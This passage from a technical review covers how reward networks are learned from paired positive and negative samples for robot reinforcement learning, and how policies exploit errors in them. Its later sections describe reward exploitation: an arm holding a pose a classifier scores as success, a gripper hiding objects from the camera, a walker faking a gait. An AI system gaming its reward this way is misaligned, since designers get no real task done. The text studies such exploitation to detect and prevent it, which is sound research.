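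The 2022 loop largely avoids both problems. Each skill has its own policy and its own fixed reward network, so the meaning of a skill cannot drift, and the robots do not observe their location. Keeping the skills separate in this way requires training a policy again in every round, whereas METRA and GenDa train one policy for all skills together.

No published work appears to have compared the loop directly with these newer methods. The experiments on METRA, LEADS and GenDa do not include it as a baseline, and Shabbar proposed a change to the loop in a follow-up but did not test it. Comparing the published numbers does not help either, because the later experiments mostly measure how much ground the skills cover, while Meier and Mujika measured speed in a different simulator. Their results are best read as a comparison with the methods of their time.

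*COLLIE* (2026) describes recent work that uses prior knowledge or human preferences to steer skill discovery towards useful or safe behaviour, instead of discovering skills without guidance. Such guidance could help the robot at the desk learn the arrangement its owner wants.

Other researchers discover skills without task rewards but use those skills to pursue a task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns skills from the screen image while it plays. The skills earn reward for increasing or decreasing learned features that change slowly over time, such as those that distinguish regions connected by few routes. The agent trains all the skills at once from the same stored experience. A separate network learns from the game's score when to use a skill and when to choose a single action.

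On a set of ten difficult Atari games, Wayfarer has the best results among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, with some of its largest gains in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Wayfarer also trains on the game's score, so its results are not directly comparable with those of Meier and Mujika's agent, which reached four rooms without using the score.

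## Other ways to choose the two sets

A reward network learns whatever separates its positive samples from its negative ones. Similar training with other pairs of sets produces agents that imitate people, finish assembly tasks or stay close to recorded data. The first row of the table describes Meier and Mujika's loop.

| Positive samples | Negative samples | Behaviour produced | Who supplies the goal |
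|---|---|---|---|
| States reached by random actions after the policy has run | States the policy visits now or visited in earlier rounds | Goes just beyond what the agent can already do | Nobody |
| States the policy visits now | States it visited in the past | Keeps changing | Nobody |
| Demonstrations | States the policy visits now | Imitates the demonstrator | The demonstrator |
| Images of the finished task | Images of failures and near misses | Finishes the task | The person who labels the images |
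| Successful episodes | Failed episodes | Finishes the task, with feedback along the way | Whoever judges each episode |
| Demonstrations | The same demonstrations with noise added | Stays close to the demonstrations | The demonstrator |
| Runs with few random actions | Runs with more random actions | Avoids the demonstrator's slips | The demonstrator |

### Current states against past states

An agent can explore by comparing what it does now with what it used to do. Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine (2017), in *EX²*, trained a discriminator for each state in the agent's latest batch of runs. That state, x*, is the only positive sample, and the negatives come from a store of earlier states. The discriminator D maximises

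log D(x*) + mean_past log(1 − D(x)),

and its best output at x* is

D(x*) = 1 / (1 + P(x*)),

where P(x*) is the state's share of the store. Rearranging gives P = (1 − D)/D, so the discriminator's output reveals how common the state was. The agent receives a bonus proportional to −log P on top of any task reward. Before scaling, a state that makes up 10% of the store earns 2.3 and one that makes up 0.1% earns 6.9.

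Training thousands of discriminators would be slow, so Fu and colleagues tried two shortcuts, using a single network that takes x* as a second input and sharing each discriminator among neighbouring states in a run. They also added noise inside the network. Without it, a powerful discriminator could distinguish every camera image from every other, and all states would look equally new.

The method did best in a first-person maze built on the video game *Doom*, where the agent has to cross eight rooms to find the only reward. The single network scored 0.79 there, compared with 0.44 for the best earlier exploration method tested and 0.25 for an agent without a bonus. The single network also far outscored the shared discriminators on a simulated half-cheetah with a sparse reward, by 173 to 3.6.

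Le Tolguenec, Besse and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration by Running Away from the Past*, compare all the current states with all the past ones. If ρ(s) is the share of time the current policy spends in state s and μ(s) is the share in the past, the reward is

r(s) = log [ ρ(s) / (βρ(s) + (1 − β)μ(s)) ],

where β is a number between 0 and 1. A classifier supplies this reward directly. Its positives are current states, its negatives are a mixture of current and past states in the proportions β and 1 − β, and its logit converges to r. After each update, new samples replace a fraction β of the past store, so old experience gradually loses weight.

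With β = 0.1 in the corridor, a cell the agent has never visited before gives a reward of log 10, or about 2.3. A cell that is as common now as in the past gives 0, and one that has fallen from 20% of the agent's time to 1% gives −2.9. The policy maximises the average of this reward plus an entropy bonus. Le Tolguenec and colleagues derive the objective from a lower bound on how much each update increases the entropy of the agent's whole experience. That entropy is highest when the agent has spread its time evenly over all states.

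Both methods label the current policy's states positive, whereas Meier and Mujika label them negative. The negatives in both methods are older states, which the current states soon join, so the agent does not get trapped as it would if the labels in the loop were swapped. Fu and colleagues describe the policy as helping the discriminator, since both gain when new states are easy to recognise. The reward for visiting any one place falls as the store of negatives fills with states from that place.

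The drawback is that the policy has to reach something new by chance before the reward can favour it. If the corridor agent stays in cells 0 to 3 in every batch, with the same share of time in each, the current and past sets are identical and no cell gets a higher reward than another. Meier and Mujika's random phase could take the agent to cells 4 to 6. The advantage of comparing current and past sets is that every positive sample is a state the policy has just reached, so a lucky random walk cannot lead to a task that is too hard.

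Comparing present and past can also reward trivial novelty. Le Tolguenec and colleagues measured how much of the surrounding space several simulated robots covered with each method, scoring the best run of any method as 100. With the reward above, the ant scored 1.2, less than the 4.4 of an agent with no exploration reward. Like Park and colleagues, they attribute this to joint movements that don't move the ant to new places. The formula treats any two different states as equally different, whether they are one step or a thousand steps apart.

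Their second version replaces the logarithm with a network f whose output, like that of METRA's φ, can change by at most 1 per step. Training raises f on current states and lowers it on past ones, so the agent earns the most reward in states that take many steps to reach from its old ones. With this version the ant scored 78, compared with 23 for METRA, the next best method. That is a factor of 3.3 according to the paper's table, although its text gives the lead as sixfold. The new version also had the highest average on three of the other four robots, though its lead on the humanoid was within the noise. On the half-cheetah it scored 40, while the best method scored 93.

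Meier and Mujika's network doesn't account for distance either, so it could have the same problem. Their ant still learned to run, but they measured its speed, not the ground it covered, so the two results don't conflict.

The simpler version can also work when combined with a task reward. When Le Tolguenec and colleagues added the reward for running and phased out the exploration reward over the first half of training, the logarithmic version scored 13,826 on the half-cheetah, against 12,197 for the task reward alone. The distance-based version did well on most robots but scored only 1,036 on the one-legged hopper, where the task reward alone scored 3,875.

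### Demonstrations against the policy's own states

If the positives are recordings of someone doing a task, the same kind of classifier teaches imitation. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced this pairing in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), and adversarial motion priors apply it to motion recordings. The discriminator maximises

mean_demo log D(s, a) + mean_policy log(1 − D(s, a)),

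where s is a state and a the action taken there. The policy trains on a reward that increases with D, and the two take turns. In *EX²* the policy earns more when the discriminator can recognise its states, while in GAIL it earns more when the discriminator mistakes them for the demonstrator's.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, give the step that explains where this leads. If a state and action make up a share p_demo of the demonstrations and p_policy of the agent's experience, the best discriminator satisfies

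D / (1 − D) = p_demo / p_policy.

Methods in this family often use the logarithm of this ratio as the reward. Suppose the demonstrator spends 20% of the time gripping the pencil case. An agent that grips it 1% of the time receives a reward of log 20, or 3.0, for each step of gripping. At 10% it receives 0.69, at 20% it receives 0, and at 40% it receives −0.69. Once the agent matches the demonstrations everywhere, D is 1/2 and the reward is zero in every state. If the reward is −log(1 − D) instead, it is 0.69 in every state. Either way, a uniform reward gives the agent nothing more to learn from.

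Stopping here is right for imitation, because the average log-ratio reward reaches its maximum of zero when the two distributions are equal. But the agent has no incentive to outperform the demonstrator, and the final discriminator gives nearly the same output for every input, so it would be a poor reward for training a new agent from scratch. Unlike GAIL, which keeps the same positives throughout, Meier and Mujika's loop brings in new ones at each refit.

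### Successes against failures

Demonstrations show both how to do a task and what the result should be. If only the result matters, the positives can be images of the finished task. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) uses such a reward to train a robot arm to insert parts, including a computer memory module and a busbar that carries power across a data-centre tray.

Before training the policy, an operator steers the arm and holds down a button whenever the task is complete. This gives about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative frames per task. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a part that is only halfway in, one that sits crookedly, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. A small classifier on top of a pretrained image network learns to separate the two sets in 100 updates. It then stays frozen, and the agent receives 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85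 and 0 otherwise. (VICE, by contrast, keeps retraining its classifier on the agent's own states.)

The near misses matter because they determine which features the classifier must use. If every failure showed the arm far from the socket, the classifier could separate the sets perfectly by checking whether the gripper was near the socket, and an agent could get the reward by hovering there. For the robot at the desk, useful negatives would show the pencil case beside the notebook, on top of it, or behind it but still in the gripper.

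The finished policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on the four tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much the reward contributed, because the baseline used the same kind of classifier and scored between 85% and 100%. Johannsmeier and Narang instead changed the arm's controller and how the operator guided it. They say the near misses reduce false positives, which is very plausible, but they report no run without near misses. The reward is also sparse, so the agent needed 20 demonstrations at the start and frequent human corrections during training.

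Tsao and colleagues get denser feedback from the same kind of judgement. Their method, success visitation matching, needs only a verdict on each episode. Every state and action from a successful episode becomes a positive sample, and everything from a failed one becomes a negative sample. The reward is

r = r_outcome + λ · clip(log(w₊ / w₋), −c, c),

where r_outcome is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, w₊ and w₋ are how common the state and action are in successful and failed episodes, λ is a weight and c limits the size of the extra term. A discriminator estimates the ratio, as in GAIL. When the task was to put a bowl on a plate, approaching the bowl earned reward and moving towards a nearby drawer cost some.

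Extra rewards can distract an agent from its task, as with the soccer player that keeps touching the ball. Tsao and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to the best policy under their reward if the environment is deterministic and the shares are exact counts for each time step. They argue that an action that once led to success from a given state can do so again. The proof does not cover their experiments, which use one neural network for all time steps, or real robots, which are not deterministic, so the evidence in those settings is empirical.

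Tsao and colleagues started from pretrained robot policies and continued training them on 16 simulated kitchen tasks, where the final success rates exceeded 80%. On three tasks in a second simulator, their method reached about 90%, while the other rewards brought no improvement. With their method, a large pretrained model reached 90% success in roughly half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone. On a real robot arm, success rates exceeded 80% on all three tasks, including two on which the agent had learned nothing from the outcome reward. The simulated results are averages of only three runs each.

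They argue that the positive set has to keep growing. In one comparison, a version of GAIL that used only successes from before training as positives did worse than their method. But that version also labelled every later episode negative, including the successful ones, so the agent may have lost reward for succeeding. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from that labelling and how much from the fixed positive set. When they gave both methods 200 demonstrations and trained a policy from scratch, GAIL did as well as their method.

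In another test they replaced a share α of the negatives with successful episodes, and learning slowed as α grew. They conclude that penalising failure matters. The ratio in the reward becomes w₊ / (αw₊ + (1 − α)w₋), which allows a check on that reading, leaving λ and clipping aside:

| State and action | Reward at α = 0 | Reward at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times as common in successes | 2.2 | 0.59 |
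| Nine times as common in failures | −2.2 | −1.6 |

The change shrinks the bonus for good states more than the penalty for bad ones, and halves the gap between them. The slower learning could therefore come from the smaller gap rather than from anything specific to penalties. Either way, keeping successes out of the negative set is worthwhile.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains on successful and failed episodes, but estimates the probability that the current attempt will succeed. A discriminator trained on equal numbers of samples from each set gives a different value. If only one episode in ten succeeds, a state equally common in successes and failures gets 0.5 from such a discriminator, while its success probability is 0.1.

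Their reward model, eVTA₀, is a vision-language model that receives the task description and the most recent images. At the end of an episode, its target is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At every earlier step, the target is a slowly updated copy's prediction once the next image is available. Repeated training propagates the final success or failure label back to earlier steps, much as a value network propagates reward.

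Wu and colleagues give the agent a reward of p − 1, where p is the predicted probability. They subtract 1 to avoid survival bias. An agent that hovers for 100 steps at p = 0.9 would collect 90 if the reward were p, but under their formula it loses 10. If failure ends the episode early, the formula could introduce termination bias instead.

In tests on four groups of simulated tasks, with 6,400 training episodes each, training with the reward raised success rates by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points over the starting policy. On the group with the longest tasks, the gain was 10.8 points, compared with 2.2 for a hand-written reward. A plain success-or-failure reward lowered performance by 1.4 points, and Robometer, an earlier reward model, lowered it by 13.8.

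As the policy improves, it reaches situations missing from the reward model's training data, so Wu and colleagues also retrained the reward model on new episodes between rounds of policy training. On real robots, this raised overall success rates by 20–26% over the starting policy and by 8–12% over policies trained with a fixed reward model. Under conditions unlike the original training data, the advantage over the fixed model was 15–20%. The fixed model had trained on the same accumulated episodes, and the policies had equal training budgets, so the comparison is good evidence for updating the reward model along with the policy.

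### Data against noisy copies of it

Sometimes the agent cannot practise because mistakes would be dangerous or expensive, so it has to learn from a fixed set of recordings. It then has no states of its own to use as negatives. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) makes negatives by adding random noise to the states and actions in the demonstrations.

Their reward estimates how often the demonstrator visits a state and action. A network learns the successor representation, a vector M that forecasts the features φ which will follow, with later ones discounted:

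M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γM(s′, a′).

The length of M is the reward. Because neural networks often give high values to unfamiliar inputs, Azad and colleagues train the reward of each noisy copy towards

exp(−d/σ²) × (reward of the original),

where d is the distance between the copy and the original, measured on their features and actions, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls. At d = σ² the target is 37% of the original reward, and at twice that distance it is 14%. Unlike Meier and Mujika's two fixed targets, this produces a slope that leads back to the demonstrations.

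To test the effect of the noisy negatives, they added increasing noise to expert recordings of a simulated hand moving a ball and scored them with the learned reward. A model trained without the negatives scored slightly corrupted recordings almost as high as the originals, while a model trained with them scored the corrupted recordings much lower. On three object-handling tasks, policies trained with the reward that used negatives had similar or better results, with larger gains on the harder tasks.

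The learned reward can sometimes replace a hand-written one. With one of the two learning algorithms Azad and colleagues tried, agents trained on the learned reward scored 117 on a hammering task, compared with 71 for agents trained on the true reward, where 100 is expert performance. On four running and hopping robots, the learned reward led to slightly to moderately lower scores than the true reward. The negatives cover only the immediate surroundings of the demonstrations, and they warn that an agent free to explore could leave that area and find meaningless high rewards.

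D-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2019, uses noise to rank whole runs. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then runs that policy with more and more random actions mixed in. The reward network learns to give a higher total reward to the run with fewer random actions, as a preference model learns from human comparisons, but no person has to rank the runs. If the trend from very noisy to slightly noisy runs continues past the demonstrations, the reward can favour behaviour better than the demonstrator's.

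States reached by random actions therefore count as bad in D-REX and good in Meier and Mujika's loop. Suppose an agent walks to cell 12 of the corridor and then takes random actions that leave it somewhere in cells 9 to 15. If a demonstrator chose cell 12 because the goal is there, the other cells are mistakes. If cell 12 is only as far as the agent has learned to go, cells 13 to 15 are progress. The samples are the same in both cases, and their labels depend on whether the designer believes the original behaviour was already good.

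### Choosing between them

When someone can recognise success, it is usually best to use successes as positives and failures as negatives. If the agent already succeeds now and then, labelling each episode as a success or failure is enough, and both success visitation matching and success probabilities turn those labels into feedback at every step. If the agent almost never succeeds, it needs help to reach its first successes, which the PAKT robots got from demonstrations and corrections. A frozen image classifier suits tasks whose result is visible in a single frame, if its negatives include near misses.

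When only examples exist, GAIL fits if the agent can practise. If it has to learn from recordings alone, the demonstrations can be the positive set and noisy copies of them the negative set. Ranking runs by how much noise was added to the actions is worth considering when the demonstrator is competent but makes slips. It would make little sense with a demonstrator so poor that random actions wouldn't make the runs worse.

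When there is no goal, Meier and Mujika's loop suits someone who wants a set of separate skills. Comparing current with past states suits an agent that should explore as widely as possible, or one that needs a temporary exploration bonus alongside a task reward. If the observation includes many joint angles and forces, the distance-based version is the safer choice for wide exploration.

A few hundred labelled photographs, including many near misses, would probably work better for the robot at the desk than any number of exploration rounds.

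## When the policy exploits errors in the reward network

The people who label those photographs can include only the situations they think of, and a robot will encounter others during training. The reward network outputs a number for any observation, however little it resembles the samples the network was trained on. If that number is mistakenly high, reinforcement learning steers the policy towards that observation. The result is reward exploitation, in which the policy earns a high reward from the network without doing what the designers wanted.

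### A robot arm and a frozen classifier

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a case from Berkeley in which a robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker. The reward came from a classifier trained to distinguish images of success from other images. The trained policy moved the arm into a peculiar position for which the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, even though the object was not on the marker.

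The classifier's training data contained no negative examples of that kind, so nothing in training kept its output low for them. A policy tries many arm positions during training, and it can exploit the classifier if even one of them gets a wrongly high output.

If the learned reward keeps rising while the robot's success rate stays flat, the policy has probably found an error in the reward network. Adding more failure images helps, as with the near misses in PAKT, but Singh points out that a fixed set of negatives would have to cover everything the robot could reach.

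### Adding the policy's own states as negatives

Variational inverse control with events (VICE) gets its negative samples from the policy, so the user supplies only examples of success. VICE trains the policy using the current classifier as the reward, collects the states the policy visits, and retrains the classifier to separate them from the success examples. If the policy has learned to hold the arm in an odd position, images of that position become negatives and their reward falls. Meier and Mujika's loop uses its negative samples in the same way.

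Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, compared this method with a frozen classifier whose negatives came from a random policy. They also trained an agent on the true success signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance to the goal over five runs, with the reported spreads.

| Task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
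|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 ± 0.29 | 0.20 ± 0.19 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |
| Ant walking to a goal | 500 | 2.71 ± 0.75 | 0.64 ± 0.32 | 1.61 ± 1.35 |
| Arm pushing an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 ± 0.01 | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so it made almost no progress with the frozen classifier. In a second version, where the agent had to reach the goal once rather than stay there, the ant ended 3.93 metres from the goal with the frozen classifier, further away than it started. The maze results are too noisy to show a difference between the two methods.

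VICE also did better than the true success signal on the pushing task, and did better on average on the ant task. The true signal is sparse, whereas the classifier's output tends to rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that used the exact positions of the arm and the object.

The discriminator in VICE has a special form,

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

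where f is the learned part and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The reward log D − log(1 − D) then simplifies to f − log π(a|s), which is the learned part plus an entropy bonus. In GAIL, the discriminator's output becomes the same everywhere once the agent matches the demonstrations. Here D can equal 1/2 everywhere while f still differs between states, so a useful reward can remain after training.

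VICE still depends on the success examples the user supplies at the start. If there are too few, the classifier can memorise them and give a low output to every other success. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual requirement at around 50,000 examples for image observations. The original method also needed millions of steps of experience, which is too many for most real robots.

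### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

Singh and colleagues reduced both requirements with VICE-RAQ, which adds active queries. At fixed intervals, the program picks the state with the highest success probability from those seen since the last query and shows its image to a person, who labels whether the task is complete.

Singh and colleagues found that asking for labels on the most uncertain cases, a common rule in active learning, worked poorly. If the reward network gives one image a success probability of 0.5 and another 0.98, the rule selects the first. But the policy is heading for the second, so a mistake there does more damage, and only a state with a high output can be a false success.

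The queries were tested both with VICE's automatic negatives (VICE-RAQ) and without them (RAQ). A "no" from the person adds a negative sample in RAQ but changes nothing in VICE-RAQ, because every state the policy visits there is already a negative. The queries in VICE-RAQ therefore mainly supply new examples of success, while the automatic negatives deal with exploitation.

They also switched to a learning algorithm that reuses old experience, and smoothed the classifier with mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. If an image of success makes up 70% of the blend and an image of failure 30%, the target is 0.7. The classifier's output then changes more gradually between failure and success, so the policy gets more reward as it moves closer to success.

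On a real robot arm, the method needed about 80 success images, 25 to 75 queries and one to four hours of practice. Each success rate below comes from ten trials.

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book into a free slot on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

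The frozen classifier failed completely on three different tasks, which is strong evidence against using one without further correction, at least with a small set of examples. The differences between the other methods are less certain. Singh and colleagues trained each method five times per task in simulation, and the results for RAQ and VICE varied greatly between runs, so another training run on the real robot might have reversed their order. VICE-RAQ was more consistent, and after each of its five runs it opened a simulated cabinet door in nearly every trial.

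VICE-RAQ cannot correct for a person's wrong answers, or for images that don't show whether the task is complete. Like VICE, it also has the problem that states in which the robot succeeds become negatives.

### Reward delusion

A reward network can also learn from numerical scores instead of success labels. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained such networks on camera images from simulated tasks, using 50 or 200 recorded runs scored with the true reward. They call a large overestimate of the reward in a region far from the scored data "reward delusion".

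The policies exploited several errors in the reward network. When the task was to lift a toy banana, the arm dropped it and moved the gripper out of the camera's view, where the predicted reward stayed high. On a block-stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera. A two-legged walker held a pose that looked like walking without moving forward.

One possible remedy is to train several networks from different starting weights and use their lowest prediction. In the walking task, this worked better than a single network at first, but performance soon got worse. All the networks had learned from the same runs, so they could all be wrong about the same unfamiliar images.

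Xu and Denil instead trained a separate discriminator to recognise where the predictions are reliable. The agent receives the predicted reward if the discriminator's output is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. The scored images are its positive samples, but the agent's own images are harder to label. Many resemble the scored ones closely enough for the predictions to be right, so labelling them all negative would teach the discriminator to reject good predictions.

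In both VICE and GAIL, the agent receives less reward for the same correct behaviour as it improves. Suppose that a share η of the agent's states are successes, and consider a state that occurs only in successes and is as common among them as among the demonstrations. If an ordinary discriminator counts all the agent's states as negatives, its optimal output for this state is 1/(1 + η), which falls from near 1 to 0.5 as η rises from near 0 to 1. The discriminator may also start to separate the agent's states from the demonstrations using features unrelated to the task.

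### Treating the agent's states as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning avoids this problem by treating the agent's states as a mixture. Write ℓ₁ for the loss when the correct label is positive and ℓ₀ for the loss when it is negative. Since a share η of the agent's states are successes,

mean_agent ℓ₀ = η mean_success ℓ₀ + (1 − η) mean_failure ℓ₀.

The failures have no labels, but the demonstrations can stand in for the successes. Rearranging gives the term for failures,

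(1 − η) mean_failure ℓ₀ = mean_agent ℓ₀ − η mean_demo ℓ₀.

The corrected loss is then

L = η mean_demo ℓ₁ + max(−β, mean_agent ℓ₀ − η mean_demo ℓ₀),

where β is a small allowance, zero or more. The true loss on failures cannot be negative, but a flexible network can push the estimate below zero by memorising the demonstrations. The maximum limits how far that can go.

With the logistic loss, the best output for a state becomes η p_demo / p_agent, capped at 1, where p_demo and p_agent are the state's shares of the two sets. The table shows this output for the same success-only state.

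| Share of successes in the agent's states | Ordinary discriminator | Corrected, with the right η | Corrected, with η fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1 | 0.56 |

The weakness of the remedy, shown in the last column, is that the correct η grows as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil keep it fixed and choose it by trial and error. If η is too low, the discriminator starts to reject successes again. If it is too high, the discriminator accepts too many states. For example, when 10% of the agent's states are successes, the discriminator should give 0.1 to a state equally common in the demonstrations and the agent's experience, but with η at 0.5 it gives 0.5. In their lifting experiments, the discriminator labeled every run a failure when η was low and every run a success when η was high, and 0.5 worked best.

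The correction helped most on the harder tasks. With learned scores and the corrected discriminator, the lifting policy performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, and the stacking policy reached the best possible performance. With an uncorrected discriminator, the stacking policy started well, then stopped improving and got worse. Each result is an average of five runs.

In imitation learning, the correction brought the lifting policy close to the demonstrator's level and made it learn faster than GAIL. On stacking, the corrected method did much better than GAIL but did not match the demonstrator. The 2019 preprint says the correction largely eliminated overfitting. In the conference version a year later, Xu and Denil acknowledge that some overfitting remains and that performance on both tasks eventually declines.

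### When every visited state gets zero

An accurate classifier can also be useless as a reward. If an agent has never completed its task, every state it has visited is correctly labelled a failure, and a well-trained classifier gives each one a probability of success close to 0. The rewards are then nearly identical, so they don't show the agent which actions bring it closer to completing the task.

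Making the classifier less precise is not a safe solution. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a maze in which the agent starts in the top left corner and the success examples are in the bottom right. A fully trained classifier gives almost no signal between the two. Stopping its training early, or penalising large weights, spreads some reward over the maze but creates misleading peaks where the agent can get stuck.

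Their remedy is conditional normalised maximum likelihood, which measures how easily the classifier could have accepted either label for a state. To score a state, the program:

1. adds the state to the training data as a success, retrains the classifier and records the probability p₁ that it now gives to success;
2. adds it as a failure instead, retrains and records the probability p₀ of failure;
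3. returns the reward p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

Suppose the classifier stores a separate value for each state, and the agent has visited one state eight times without success. Adding a success makes one of the nine outcomes a success, so p₁ is 1/9. Adding a failure instead makes all nine outcomes failures, so p₀ is 1. The reward is (1/9)/(1/9 + 1), or 0.1, whereas an ordinary classifier would give 0.

In general, Li and colleagues prove that the reward in this case is

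(G + 1) / (N + G + 2),

where N counts the agent's visits to the state and G counts how often it appears among the success examples. A state that appears in neither set gets 0.5, and one with 98 visits and no successes gets 0.01. The reward therefore favours rarely visited states, much like the exploration bonus in *EX²*.

With a neural network, similar states influence each other's scores, so an unvisited state that resembles the success examples scores above 0.5 and one surrounded by failures scores below it. This steers exploration towards states that resemble successes. On a task where an arm had to lift a ball, the reward rose smoothly towards the target position, even at heights the ball had never reached, whereas an ordinary classifier's output changed abruptly.

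Retraining twice for every state would take far too long, so MURAL uses MAML, the meta-learning method from Shabbar's proposal, to find starting weights from which a single gradient step approximates each retraining. This makes the calculation several orders of magnitude faster. Without the meta-learning, the single step gave much worse results.

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a walking ant and a robotic hand. It learned faster than VICE and reached a better final result than most of the other methods. VICE sometimes rewarded straight-line closeness to the goal and left the agent stuck, whereas MURAL led the agent around the obstacle. With MURAL, the agent visited only about 70% of the states, which suggests that the success examples guided it. Adding a count-like bonus to an ordinary classifier did not work nearly as well.

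MURAL rewards unfamiliar states, while Xu and Denil's discriminator is meant to cut their reward to zero. Both approaches can be sensible. MURAL adds every visited state to the negatives, so an undeserved reward of 0.5 shrinks as the agent revisits the state. A fixed reward model has no such correction, so an undeserved reward would last throughout training. Even so, rewarding unfamiliar states could lead the agent to waste time on trivial novelty, as with the ant's joint movements.

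### Noise from an undertrained discriminator

When the reward network is retrained while the policy learns, its early outputs are often too high or too low, so the policy learns from a noisy reward. The poorly trained policy then collects uninformative samples, which slows the network's training.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, measured the cost of this noise by replacing the discriminator with one that had already finished training. Their main test was an agent that moves a small window over an image to help a classifier recognise a digit. With the pretrained discriminator, the agent learned faster and reached higher accuracy. (They call this replacement "reward hacking", a term that usually means reward exploitation.)

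They then asked which reward formula is least affected by the noise. The usual choice is the logarithm of the discriminator's output for the correct label, as in DIAYN. Suppose that a perfect discriminator would output 0.1, but the real one outputs 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half. Although the errors in the output average to zero, the reward is too low by 0.69 in one case and too high by 0.41 in the other, for an average error of −0.14. The same errors around an output of 0.8 give an average of only −0.002. The logarithm therefore penalises the agent most where the discriminator is least certain, which is common early in training.

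A linear reward has no such bias. Li and colleagues use

r = max(q − p, 0),

where q is the discriminator's output for the correct label and p is the probability of guessing that label by chance. In a four-room grid with 128 skills to learn, this simple formula found almost as many skills as a method that trains a whole group of discriminators and rewards the agent where they disagree. It also gave the best results in digit recognition and in a robot task that involved counting partly hidden objects. These are averages of three runs. With the pretrained discriminator, all three formulas they tested performed similarly, so the advantage probably does come from handling noise better.

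Meier and Mujika's clipped reward has the same shape as the formula above. If D is the output of a logistic discriminator trained on their samples with the same weights, their ideal least-squares output is 2a(D − 1/2). Clipping makes this 2a max(D − 1/2, 0), which is 2a times the formula with p = 1/2. They chose clipping for a different reason, but it should also make the reward less sensitive to small errors.

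The analysis assumes that the errors average out to zero. Li and colleagues checked 1,000 test samples at each of four points in training on the digit task and found that this was roughly true. A zero average doesn't protect against exploitation, because a policy does not sample errors evenly. If the network overestimates one state by 0.5 and underestimates another by 0.5, the average error is zero, but an agent that can choose between them will go to the first.

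### Why a low error can still mean a bad policy

Regret is the true return of the best possible policy minus that of the trained policy. A reward network can be almost perfectly accurate on its training data and still lead to the largest possible regret.

Suppose the robot at the desk has 100 steps, and its true reward is 1 for every step in which the pencil case is behind the notebook. Moving the case takes 20 steps, so the best return is 80, ignoring discounting. The reward network is right about every image except those in which the gripper blocks the camera, for which it outputs 1 instead of 0. Blocking the camera takes 5 steps.

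| Behaviour | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Put the case behind the notebook | 80 | 80 |
| Block the camera | 95 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward blocks the camera, and its regret is 80. If one image in 1,000 shows a blocked camera, the network is 99.9% accurate. If one in a million does, the network is 99.9999% accurate, but the regret is still 80 because the agent has moved from a distribution in which the error is rare to one in which it occurs at almost every step.

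A low enough average error would rule this out, but only if the data contain blocked views. If the average error is ε and blocked views make up a share d of the data, the error on them is at most ε/d. Keeping it below 0.1 requires an ε below 0.0001 when d is one in 1,000, and below 0.0000001 when d is one in a million. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, makes the general point that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret.

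### Testing a reward network before use

Accuracy on held-out samples is the easiest test to run, and it catches some problems. Xu and Denil tracked two discriminators on the lifting task, using demonstrations held out of training. GAIL's discriminator continued to accept the demonstrations it had trained on, but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The corrected discriminator kept accepting all of them. A falling held-out score is a good reason to stop training, but a high score is weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward network, because held-out samples usually come from the same sources as the training samples and leave out the same situations.

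A map of the reward shows what the network outputs for states between the samples. In a maze, the designer can calculate the output for every position and look for peaks in the wrong places or large flat areas. For the ball-lifting task, Li and colleagues drew MURAL's reward at several heights. Maps become less reliable with more dimensions. A robot's observation may contain 100 numbers, and a map of two or three of them can easily miss an error that depends on the others.

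A more demanding test is to freeze the reward network, train a new policy on it and watch what the policy does. The policy searches for high outputs much more thoroughly than a person could. Training several policies is better, because one may miss an error that another finds. If time is short, a person can look at the highest-scoring states from each run, as in VICE-RAQ, instead of watching whole episodes.

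This test matters most when the reward network was trained alongside a policy. In the original version of VICE, the negatives come from the latest policy. The final classifier may therefore have lost what it learned about an earlier exploit, and a fresh policy could find that exploit again. Keeping old negatives, as the archive in Meier and Mujika's loop does, reduces this risk.

In their maze ablations, Meier and Mujika also trained new agents on stored reward networks. They counted any positive reward as a success, so the results cannot show whether an agent found the states in the positive samples or other states that the network rewarded by mistake.

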